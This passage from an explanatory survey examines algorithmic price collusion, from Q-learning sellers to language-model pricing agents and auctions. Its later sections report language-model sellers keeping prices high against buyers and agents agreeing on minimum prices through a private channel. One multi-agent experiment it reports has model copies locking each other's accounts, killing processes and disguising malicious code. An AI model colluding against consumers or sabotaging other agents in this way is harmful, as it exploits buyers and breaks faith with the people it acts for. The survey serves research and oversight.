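$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller at the end, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 85 per cent in the main experiment and between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. A common result was that both sellers charged 1.78. Each then earns about 0.32 per round, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

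To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. When the price before the cut was 1.78, the other seller charged about 1.54 on average in the next round. The seller that had made the cut also kept its price low in that round, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation, although nobody had programmed them to do so and they could not communicate.

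Two variations support this reading. Sellers without memory cannot punish anyone, and they ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Sellers that care little about the future have little to fear from punishment, and their profit gain fell to 16 per cent when $\delta$ was 0.35. Up to 12 percentage points of that gain could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the grid.

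### An equilibrium that regret does not detect

A steady price of 1.78 leaves each seller with external regret, as the steady price of 8 does in the small market, so it is not a CCE of the stage game. Against the same rival prices, a seller would have earned about 0.354 per round at a fixed price of 1.62, compared with about 0.322 at 1.78.

The rival's response outweighs that gain of about 0.03. If both sellers charge 1.54 for one round after the cut, the seller that cut its price loses about 0.07 compared with staying at 1.78, and it keeps losing until prices recover.

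Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if neither seller could earn more by switching to another strategy while the other kept its own. Calvano and colleagues tested for this and found that about half of the sessions in their main experiment ended in such an equilibrium. Across all sessions, sellers lost an average of only 0.2 per cent of their profit by not responding optimally. The strategies were rarely optimal in situations the sellers no longer reached, so few of the threats were fully credible in the economists' sense.

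### Was it punishment?

A fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut does not prove that a threat was keeping them high. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample with two sellers and two prices, high and low. Both sellers start at the high price and stay there unless, in the previous round, Seller 1 charged low and Seller 2 charged high, in which case both charge low. If Seller 1 is forced to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. But Seller 1 never responds when Seller 2 undercuts it, so Seller 2 could undercut it forever. A test that forces only Seller 1 to cut its price would miss this.

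Den Boer and colleagues also trained Q-learning sellers with these two prices, which let them list every equilibrium. Only about 43 per cent of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with any form of punishment. But by the end, both sellers were charging the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so much of the high pricing was not supported by punishment.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, extended this criticism to the original 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers and again found that prices fell and then recovered after one seller was forced to cut its price. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 pairs, the other seller still lowered its price, to about 1.51 on average. This alone does not rule out a threat, because equilibrium strategies can respond to any departure from the usual prices.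 But in nine out of ten pairs, prices reached the same final outcome from all 225 combinations of starting prices, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

The researchers found stronger evidence against the punishment reading when they calculated the best possible strategy against each trained seller. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller that planned several rounds ahead could raise its discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both sellers were already doing the best they could in only one pair. When the researchers trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

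These results seem to contradict the finding that half of the sessions were equilibria. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the original test considered only single price changes, after which the seller returned to its learned strategy. If so, the sellers are close to an equilibrium against simple deviations but not against planned ones. They miss the more profitable strategy because they have stopped exploring and their tables contain poor estimates for situations they rarely visited.

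After a small forced price cut, both sellers went even lower before recovering. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence against a purely mechanical explanation, since a system that simply drifts back to rest should not overshoot. But neighbouring prices can have very different entries in a Q-table, so a mechanical return could also overshoot. The threat of punishment is a plausible explanation for the response to single price cuts, but the evidence does not support a general strategy of punishing the rival's deviations.

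### High prices without memory

Sellers with no memory of past prices can also reach high prices if they learn only from the prices they post. In 2021, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated such sellers in a market where a buyer pays up to 10 and the unit cost is 2. With full feedback, where a seller works out after each round what every price would have earned and updates all its estimates, prices fell quickly to cost. With partial feedback, where it updates only the estimate for the price it posted, prices settled well above cost.

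In the small market, partial feedback can mislead a seller. Suppose a seller once tried 7 when its rival was charging 3, sold nothing, and set its estimate for 7 to zero. Later both sellers settle at 8, where each earns 4. With partial feedback, the estimate for 7 stays at zero until the seller tries 7 again. With full feedback and a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate for 7 exceeds the one for 8 after six rounds, and the seller undercuts its rival.

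But partial feedback alone does not keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, traced the result to how the sellers explored. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had started every estimate very high and had each seller always post the price with the highest estimate. Each result below its estimate led the seller to try another price, until its estimates matched its results and it stopped experimenting. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration instead, the sellers almost always settled at the lowest price above cost. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also found that adding random exploration to their version brought prices closer to the competitive level.

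The 2021 note calls collusion genuine when rewards and punishments make the high prices an equilibrium, and spurious when prices are high because sellers fail to notice a profitable price cut. One test is to make the sellers care only about the current round. Genuine collusion should then disappear, because future punishment no longer matters. Prices fell to the competitive level when sellers explored at random, but stayed high when sellers started with optimistic values. By this test, the sellers in the 2020 experiment colluded genuinely. The later calculations of profitable deviations complicate this conclusion, because those sellers also missed ways to earn more.

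Correlation between the sellers' prices is another source of error. Suppose both sellers in the small market choose only between 7 and 8. Posting 7 earns more whatever the rival does. But if both always post the same price, each sees 8 earn 4 and 7 earn 3.5, and concludes that 8 is better. For 8 to look better than 7, the prices must match in more than 93 per cent of rounds, but if the choice is between 8 and 2, a match in just over 40 per cent is enough.

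The UCB sellers in Hansen, Misra and Pai's work, which explore in step, can make this kind of mistake. The sellers without memory in Banchio and Mantegazza's work on spontaneous coupling can make it too, because each seller's profit depends on both prices, so the sellers' estimates change together.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) uses a simple model to show how such errors affect the price. Its sellers estimate a demand curve from past sales rather than using Q-learning. They choose the price that maximises revenue on that curve and add a small random amount to it to keep learning. An oblivious seller relates its sales only to its own price, as if demand did not depend on its rival's price. An informed seller includes both prices in the estimate.

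In one of their examples, seller $i$ sells on average

$$d_i = 2.5 - p_i + 0.4\,p_{-i}$$

units, and costs are zero. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. Let $r$ be the amount by which the rival's price has tended to rise when the seller's own price was higher by 1. An oblivious seller then estimates that raising its price by 1 loses $1 - 0.4r$ sales, when it would really lose 1 if the rival's price stayed the same. If $r$ is positive, buyers appear less sensitive to price than they are, and the seller charges too much. If both sellers make the same error, the long-run price is

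$$p = \frac{2.5}{1.6 - 0.4r}.$$

| $r$ for both sellers | Sales each expects to lose from raising its price by 1 | Long-run price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.08 |

Sellers whose prices move exactly in step reach the price that maximizes their joint revenue without responding to each other strategically. If their prices move in opposite directions, they can end up below the competitive price.

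The value of $r$ depends on what happens in each run. Wu and Zeevi prove that when exploration fades over time, within certain limits, each seller's average price converges, but the market alone does not determine the price it converges to. In simulations of 80,000 rounds, prices mostly ended above the competitive level when the sellers reduced their exploration at the same rate. When one seller kept exploring much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level.

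The seller that explores most has an advantage. Its own random price changes dominate its data, so it learns how buyers respond and can choose the best reply to its rival's average price. The other seller generally keeps making an error that costs it revenue. Wu and Zeevi argue that this gives every oblivious seller a reason to explore more, until all explore persistently. Prices then converge to the competitive level. Their proof requires exploration to be strong relative to the error from ignoring rivals, but prices also converged in simulations that violated this condition by a factor of ten to a hundred.

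Persistent exploration lowers a seller's revenue because the seller keeps posting prices it does not believe are best. In the example, random price changes with a variance of 0.05 reduce revenue by about 2 per cent of the competitive level. Informed sellers avoid this lasting loss because they can let their exploration fade and still learn the true demand. In a mixed market, they earn the competitive revenue, while oblivious sellers earn slightly less. Wu and Zeevi conclude that each seller does best by using its rivals' prices, and they interpret high prices among oblivious sellers as a failure to learn.

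The conclusion depends on which oblivious sellers are compared. Wu and Zeevi compare informed sellers with oblivious ones that explore persistently. Two oblivious sellers that both explored little could earn more than the competitive revenue if their prices happened to move together. This arrangement is fragile because either seller could gain an advantage by exploring more, but a seller that never tests its model may not discover that advantage.

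### Training time and unfamiliar rivals

The most obvious objection to the Q-learning results is how long the sellers take to settle. In a typical setting, the sellers in the 2020 experiment needed about 850,000 rounds, which is more than 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. Den Boer and colleagues add that with $\delta = 0.95$, profits after the first 165 rounds make up less than 0.1 per cent of a seller's discounted total. By that measure, the eventual high prices are worth almost nothing to the seller.

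During those first 165 rounds the sellers price almost entirely at random. Random prices on this grid average 1.70, so even these early profits exceed the competitive level. On a grid centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than competitive pricing. Den Boer and colleagues therefore attribute the early gains to the choice of grid. They also found that the profit gain fell, most sharply on the centred grid, when they raised $\delta$ from 0.95 to very close to 1. The higher value may better reflect how much the owner of a program that reprices every few minutes cares about the distant future.

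Sellers could avoid the long wait by training their programs in a simulated market first, but each program will then meet a rival it did not train with. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained sellers, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. The new pairs kept learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rematched sellers could not learn further, and their prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Training thus produces pricing strategies that suit one partner, and new partners must develop them again in the real market.

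Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* whether owners would choose programs that do this. They trained 1,000 Q-learning sellers and grouped them by how well they colluded with their training partner and how they fared against a rival that exploited them. An owner could choose an untrained seller or one of these trained types, and could set how fast it would keep learning. They played the options against each other for 10,000 rounds, about three months at one price change every 15 minutes, and never matched a seller with its own training partner. They then looked for pairs of choices where neither owner would gain by switching.

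When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, in one such equilibrium both owners chose sellers that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit, and let them learn quickly. The profit gain was about 70 per cent. In another, where the owners randomised among several options, it was about 50 per cent. High prices can therefore appear within months, and owners can have good reason to keep the programs that produce them. This speed depends on training in a simulated market with the same costs and product qualities as the real one, which Luo and colleagues assume is free and unlimited.

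Collusion declined when both unit costs were 0.8, because undercutting became more attractive, and when sellers began with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn. When one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, high prices no longer persisted. The low-cost seller's owner preferred a competitive program, and the high-cost seller's owner chose one that was hard to exploit.

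This last result differs from the original experiment, where collusion survived much larger differences in cost. Calvano and colleagues gave both sellers the same learning settings and did not ask whether their owners would choose them. On those terms, the high prices were robust to many changes in the market:

| Market in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues | Average profit gain |
| --- | --- |
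| Two equal sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost halved | 76% |
| Identical products | more than 77% |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller entering and leaving at random | less than 60% |

Collusion is less robust to a different kind of rival. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a pre-trained Q-learning seller against a language model in runs of 1,000 rounds, ten with the Q-learning seller's learning switched on and ten with it off. No run reached sustained collusion. However, faster algorithms may weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that sellers using neural networks learned to collude sooner than Q-learning sellers in some runs, and began raising prices as soon as they were able to.

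### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied the German petrol market, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites their work as evidence that adopting pricing algorithms measurably changes competition. This claim does not explain how adoption has that effect. The same high prices could come from threats, from programs whose experiments became synchronized, or from sellers that stopped exploring too soon.

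Firms also rarely disclose which software they use, so it is unclear whether the programs at petrol stations learned by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could subpoena pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which they could not do with human managers.

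## Language models that set prices

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can set prices without the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds that Q-learning sellers need, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text. A seller only has to describe the job in words and supply recent prices and sales. In experiments, these models often reach high prices within a few dozen rounds. But no formula defines what they maximise, so it is unclear whether the theory of regret and coarse correlated equilibrium applies to them.

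### Two copies of GPT-4 in the benchmark market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) started this line of work with an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, one for each seller, set prices over 300 rounds in the benchmark logit market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. The copies could not exchange messages.

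In every round, each copy received a prompt with its goal, its unit cost and a record of the last 100 rounds. The record listed both sellers' prices but only that copy's own sales and profits. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each copy also wrote down plans and insights, which the researchers pasted into its next prompt. The researchers did not reveal the demand function or tell either copy that its rival was a program.

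The researchers compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore different strategies. The first also included an instruction to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second included permission for risky or aggressive experiments and a note that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales.

In 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the competitive level. They were clearly higher with the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' joint profit came close to the monopoly level. The hint about selling more does not explain the difference, because copies with the first prompt gave the same answer when asked. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

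### Evidence that the models avoid price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the models' written plans for an explanation. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of those came from the first prompt. But the reasons written in a plan may not be what determines a model's prices, so the researchers also tested whether such sentences affect prices.

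They restarted the runs at an early round, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its insights. The seller's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Deleting the insights cannot explain both results, because they did it each time and the price moved in opposite directions. The effects are small next to a monopoly markup of 0.92, but they show that the written plans influence prices.

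In a regression on the later rounds, sellers given the first prompt charged about 0.010 less when their rival's price had been 0.10 lower in the previous round. With the second prompt, the difference was only 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment.

The response seems too weak to deter a price cut by itself. At the monopoly price, a small equal cut by both sellers leaves each one's profit unchanged, so a seller gains as much from cutting alone as it loses from an equal cut by its rival. The rival's later cuts must therefore add up to at least the original cut to make it unprofitable. With the first prompt, the rival's response starts at 0.103 of the cut and fades over several rounds, because a seller's price also depends on its own last price, with a coefficient of 0.484. The total response is 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or about a fifth of the original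 cut. A larger cut might provoke a stronger reaction than this average suggests. But the models may also keep prices high because they expect a price war, even though a cut would not start one.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, tests what happens when the sellers differ. Its main experiments use a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before answering, in the same logit market. Each set-up had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor to use.

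Two patient sellers, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at 1.80 on average. Two short-sighted sellers, which gave no weight to future rounds, settled at 1.47, the competitive price. A patient seller paired with a short-sighted one ended at 1.62. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, they ended at 1.58. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference to the price, which settled at 1.78, but the pair took more than twice as long to reach it.

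A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, so the runs do not show whether those prices would have lasted.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. However, they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price is lower:

| Patient sellers | Average price | Reported increase over 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Increase over that price |
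| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size, though 2.00 is also a convenient round number. Five sellers never met the convergence rule, but their prices were well above the competitive level. The 1.51 figure is the lowest price in the final round, so the average was probably higher.

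The instructions had a stronger effect on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which the researchers tested in five runs per set-up. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and two short-sighted ones charged 1.05, barely above cost. When the researchers prompted the patient sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, their price fell to 1.04.

### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well buy their pricing software from different suppliers. Lee (2026) tested this case in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using four sellers and one inexpensive model each from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. All the models ran with little or no reasoning. The market was again the logit one, where the competitive price with four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

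Lee tested eleven combinations of models, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured results over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds. Profit gain means the same as in the Q-learning experiments.

| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
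| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market, so the negative figure for these sellers does not mean that they competed. Buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel, and the same was true on average with four Gemini sellers.

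Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers had higher profit gains than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, while those that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT had lower ones. Only the drop in the market with one of each model remained significant after correction for testing seven mixtures, and only on one of Lee's two tests.

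The opening prices help explain this pattern. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, until Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing them. Markets with higher opening prices tended to settle at higher prices.

In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price up, charging 1.85 on average to DeepSeek's 1.79, but DeepSeek earned more. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

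These differences lasted because Gemini and Claude rarely retaliated. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini lowered its price in the next round 22 per cent of the time and Claude 18 per cent. Many of these undercuts were small, so the figures do not show how the models would react to a large one. Still, high prices in these markets seem to depend more on the models keeping their prices unchanged than on punishing undercuts.

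### Several sellers using the same model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies a theoretical market where two sellers take advice from the same model. One parameter is the model's tendency to recommend high prices, and another, output fidelity, measures how closely its answers follow that tendency. Sellers that want consistent, reproducible answers will choose high-fidelity settings.

Below a critical level of fidelity, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, the model's initial tendency determines whether high or competitive prices persist. Even when high prices persist, recommendations are occasionally low, which makes the sellers' behaviour look less suspicious.

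The model's tendency changes as its developer retrains it on new data. If it initially favours high prices strongly enough, chance may still move it towards competition, but larger training batches make this less likely. The range of starting points where the outcome is uncertain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{b}$ for batches of size $b$, so making batches 100 times larger reduces the range to a tenth of its width.

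High prices do not require this kind of retraining. Fish and colleagues found them even though they had excluded their sellers' queries from OpenAI's training data, so the sellers could not influence each other that way. Still, the identical opening prices in Lee's experiment support the idea that a shared model can align sellers. In Hart and Mas-Colell's theory, players coordinate through a common history, but Lee's sellers chose the same price before they had any history.

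### What the seller lets the model see

Lee describes the tendency to collude as a property of the model. That may hold for one prompt and one way of presenting the market, but in other experiments the same model can produce very different prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. Cost was 0.10, and buyers would pay up to 0.36.

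In one set-up, much like that of Fish and colleagues, the model chose a price every round after receiving the full list of both sellers' recent prices. When both sellers used this set-up, buyers kept 15 per cent of the gains from trade. In another set-up, the model received only a summary of its own results at each price, and every 25 or 50 rounds it gave a probability for each of 21 prices. When both sellers used this second set-up, prices fell almost to the competitive level and buyers kept 95 per cent of the gains.

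To find out which change mattered, the researchers varied the set-up in the logit market and ran each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the gap between the price charged and the competitive price. All the changes together reduced that gap to 13 per cent of the difference between the monopoly and competitive prices. These figures are rough because results varied widely between runs.

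Hiding rivals' prices from sellers does not reliably prevent high prices. In one run, a seller that could not see its rival's prices inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the rival kept returning to them. The average price was 0.26, well above cost.

A seller can also profit from a language model without raising prices. Over 2,000 rounds, the version with summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the joint profit against standard learners such as Exp3, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. The version that saw every price did poorly against a fast learner that could calculate what each possible price would have earned. That learner priced just below the language model's high prices and took 71 per cent of the profit.

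### When the models can send messages

The pricing experiments described above did not allow messages, so any coordination was tacit. When models can communicate, they may explicitly agree on a price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each using a language model to act for one seller. All had the same wholesale cost, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

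Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded after it removed all direct communication, matching prices to the penny through a public listings board. This evidence is weaker because identical sellers would also charge the same price under competition, and the report does not give the price level or the number of runs.

The same report describes an experiment, unrelated to pricing, in which agents sabotaged each other. Three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They locked each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, one of the newer models, the agents eventually agreed on a truce.

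Other experiments with messages use auctions where both buyers and sellers make offers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models traded units of metal, each worth $80 to sellers and $100 to buyers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk, and mixing different models did not always reduce collusion. Simulated regulatory oversight did reduce it. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, reports that sellers formed cartels within eight rounds, although their instructions allowed them to stay silent.

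Models can also divide a market between them without exchanging messages. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had language models choose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product where its rival had lower costs. A court looking for an agreement would have much less evidence here than in Anthropic's message logs.

### Do these models have low regret?

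In some settings, language models behave like no-regret learners. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested several models in abstract decision problems and repeated games, where they saw after each round what every action would have earned. In most cases, their total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so their average regret per round fell. These results don't guarantee low regret against every opponent. Models that set prices also usually receive less information, and they are instructed to pursue long-run profit, which can conflict with low regret if rivals react to price cuts.

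Pricing studies mostly report prices and profits, but Bichler and colleagues also calculate external regret against the prices that rivals actually posted. Before the main experiments, they used external and swap regret, among other measures, to choose set-ups under two selection rules. One favoured low regret and stable prices, while the other excluded the set-ups with the worst regret and then favoured high profits. Under both rules, prices were nearly competitive when two copies of the same set-up competed, which is what theory predicts for sellers with low swap regret.

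Still, the first of these set-ups may not be a no-regret learner. The researchers built a simple algorithm that closely imitates it and found price sequences against which the algorithm's external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The high prices in the other experiments are often far from any CCE because they hardly change. Hartline's result on CCEs with independent prices implies that constant prices can be a CCE only if they are a Nash equilibrium.

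The demand formula makes it possible to calculate how large the regret would be if sellers stayed at some of the prices in these experiments:

| Market | Common price | Profit per round | Best fixed price | Profit at that price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers | 1.80 | 0.33 | 1.61 | 0.36 |
| Four Claude sellers, at their average price | 1.91 | 0.19 | 1.54 | 0.29 |
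| Four Gemini sellers that never left their opening price | 3.00 | 0.03 | 1.79 | 0.54 |
| Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers | 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.33 | 0.08 |

In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00. In their notes, the models described this as a stable equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave, although a seller that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round. Low prices don't guarantee low regret either, since the sellers in the last row could have more than tripled their profit by charging more.

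### Calculating regret from a price log

Researchers who ran these simulations could calculate both kinds of regret from the logs they already have. As *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) points out, the order of the rounds does not matter, only how often each combination of actions occurred. Let $N(p,q)$ be the number of rounds in which the seller posted $p$ and its rival posted $q$, and let $u(p,q)$ be the seller's profit. Over $T$ rounds, average external and swap regret are

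$$\frac{1}{T}\max_{p'} \sum_{p,q} N(p,q)\bigl[u(p',q)-u(p,q)\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\max_{p'} \sum_{q} N(p,q)\bigl[u(p',q)-u(p,q)\bigr].$$

With more than two sellers, $q$ stands for all the rivals' prices together.

One of the runs by Bichler and colleagues gives an example. Both sellers could see each other's prices. In the last 100 rounds, the first always charged the maximum of 0.36. The second also charged 0.36 in about two thirds of the rounds and undercut to 0.347, the next price on the list, in the rest. With 1,000 units sold per round and a cost of 0.10, the results per round are:

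| | First seller | Second seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual profit | 87 | 169 |
| Best fixed price on the list | 0.334 | 0.347 |
| Profit at that price | 234 | 247 |
| External regret | 147 | 78 |
| Swap regret | 147 | 78 |

The first seller's external regret is 57 per cent of the monopoly profit of 260, so this record is far from a CCE, even though the sellers together earned 98 per cent of that profit. The two kinds of regret are equal here because the first seller's price never changed. The second seller's price therefore contained no information about the first's, and a single replacement price was enough to achieve the largest gain.

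Measuring swap regret takes more care when models choose prices to the cent. If a seller never repeats a price, the calculation picks the best replacement for each round separately, as if the seller had known its rival's price in advance. Rounding prices more coarsely and using a longer log reduce this problem. Comparing early and late rounds also helps, since a learner's average regret should shrink over time. Outside a simulation, an auditor would have to estimate demand before calculating regret.

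Regret does not measure how a rival would have responded to a price cut, but simulations can test this directly. Fish and colleagues restarted runs from chosen rounds to change a model's plans, and researchers could use the same method to force one seller to cut its price and see how the others respond. Bichler and colleagues leave such tests of their high-price runs to later work.

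## Joint play that harms an outsider: auctions and three-player games

Regret measures only how well each player did for itself. In the pricing games, buyers appear as a demand curve with no moves or payoffs, so sellers can have zero regret however much buyers overpay. In an auction, the learners are the buyers, and the auctioneer is the outsider who can lose. In a three-player game, the player who loses can also be a learner.

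### Two bidders who underpay together

In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 1. Winning with a bid of $b$ earns a bidder $1-b$, which is what a seller without costs earns by selling at a price of $1-b$. The auction is therefore equivalent to the all-or-nothing pricing market, with low bids in place of high prices, and the shared random price of the 2/e equilibrium becomes a shared random bid. Both bidders bid 0 in 37 per cent of rounds and never more than 0.63. The auctioneer receives $1-2/e$ on average, or about 0.26, compared with about 1 in Nash equilibrium.

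Feldman and colleagues prove that this is the worst case, since the auctioneer's revenue in a CCE is at least 26 per cent of the second-highest value with any number of bidders, even if they may bid more than the item is worth to them. When all bidders value the item equally, the guaranteed share grows with the number of bidders and reaches 91 per cent for five, which parallels the fall in sellers' joint profit. In a correlated equilibrium, revenue never falls below the second-highest value, so bidders with vanishing swap regret cannot underpay in this way.

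Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give a small example that is easy to check. Both bidders bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, always the same as each other and each a quarter of the time. Each earns 0.271 per round on average, and no fixed bid earns more:

| Fixed bid | Share of rounds won | Profit per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just above 0 | 25% | 0.250 |
| Just above 0.46 | 50% | 0.270 |
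| Just above 0.64 | 75% | 0.270 |
| Just above 0.73 | 100% | 0.270 |

The auctioneer receives 0.46 per round.

When the bidders' values differ, the item can also go to the bidder who values it less. In an example by Feldman and colleagues, one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 2, but the lower-value bidder wins 4 per cent of the rounds. Revenue is about 0.91, whereas any Nash equilibrium would bring in at least 1. If nobody bids above their own value, the winner's value averages at least 81 per cent of the highest value. Revenue also approaches the second-highest value as the gap between the two bidders' values grows, so the auctioneer can lose the most when those values are similar.

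These results assume that each bidder's value is fixed and known. In many auctions, a bidder's value is private and changes from one item to the next. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, study that case for bidders who draw their values from the same distribution. They find that, under some technical conditions, the competitive outcome is the only CCE of a first-price auction if higher values are always less likely than lower ones, which is not true of a bell curve.

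Suppose instead that high values are common, so that a value is below $v$ with probability $v^2$. In the competitive equilibrium with two bidders, a bidder with value $v$ bids $2v/3$, so even a certain win at that bid would leave it only $v/3$. If both bid 0 and a coin decides the winner, a bidder with value $v$ expects $v/2$. Ahunbay and Bichler show that such gains can support CCEs in which bidders with high values pool at a low bid. All-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, have a unique CCE under much milder conditions, so the payment rule matters as well as the algorithms.

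### What common bidding algorithms do

Online advertising is the main market where software bids against software. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found bids on Bing's advertising system were consistent with no-regret learning, so it is important to know which equilibria such learners reach.

In first-price auctions with fixed values, the evidence is mostly reassuring. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the bidder with the higher value wins almost every time and pays about the second-highest value if the joint play of two mean-based bidders settles into a stable distribution. Mean-based bidders cannot settle on the four bids above. Against a rival using only those bids, bidding 0.01 earns more on average than bidding 0, so the low bids drop out one after another, as high prices did in the pricing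 market.

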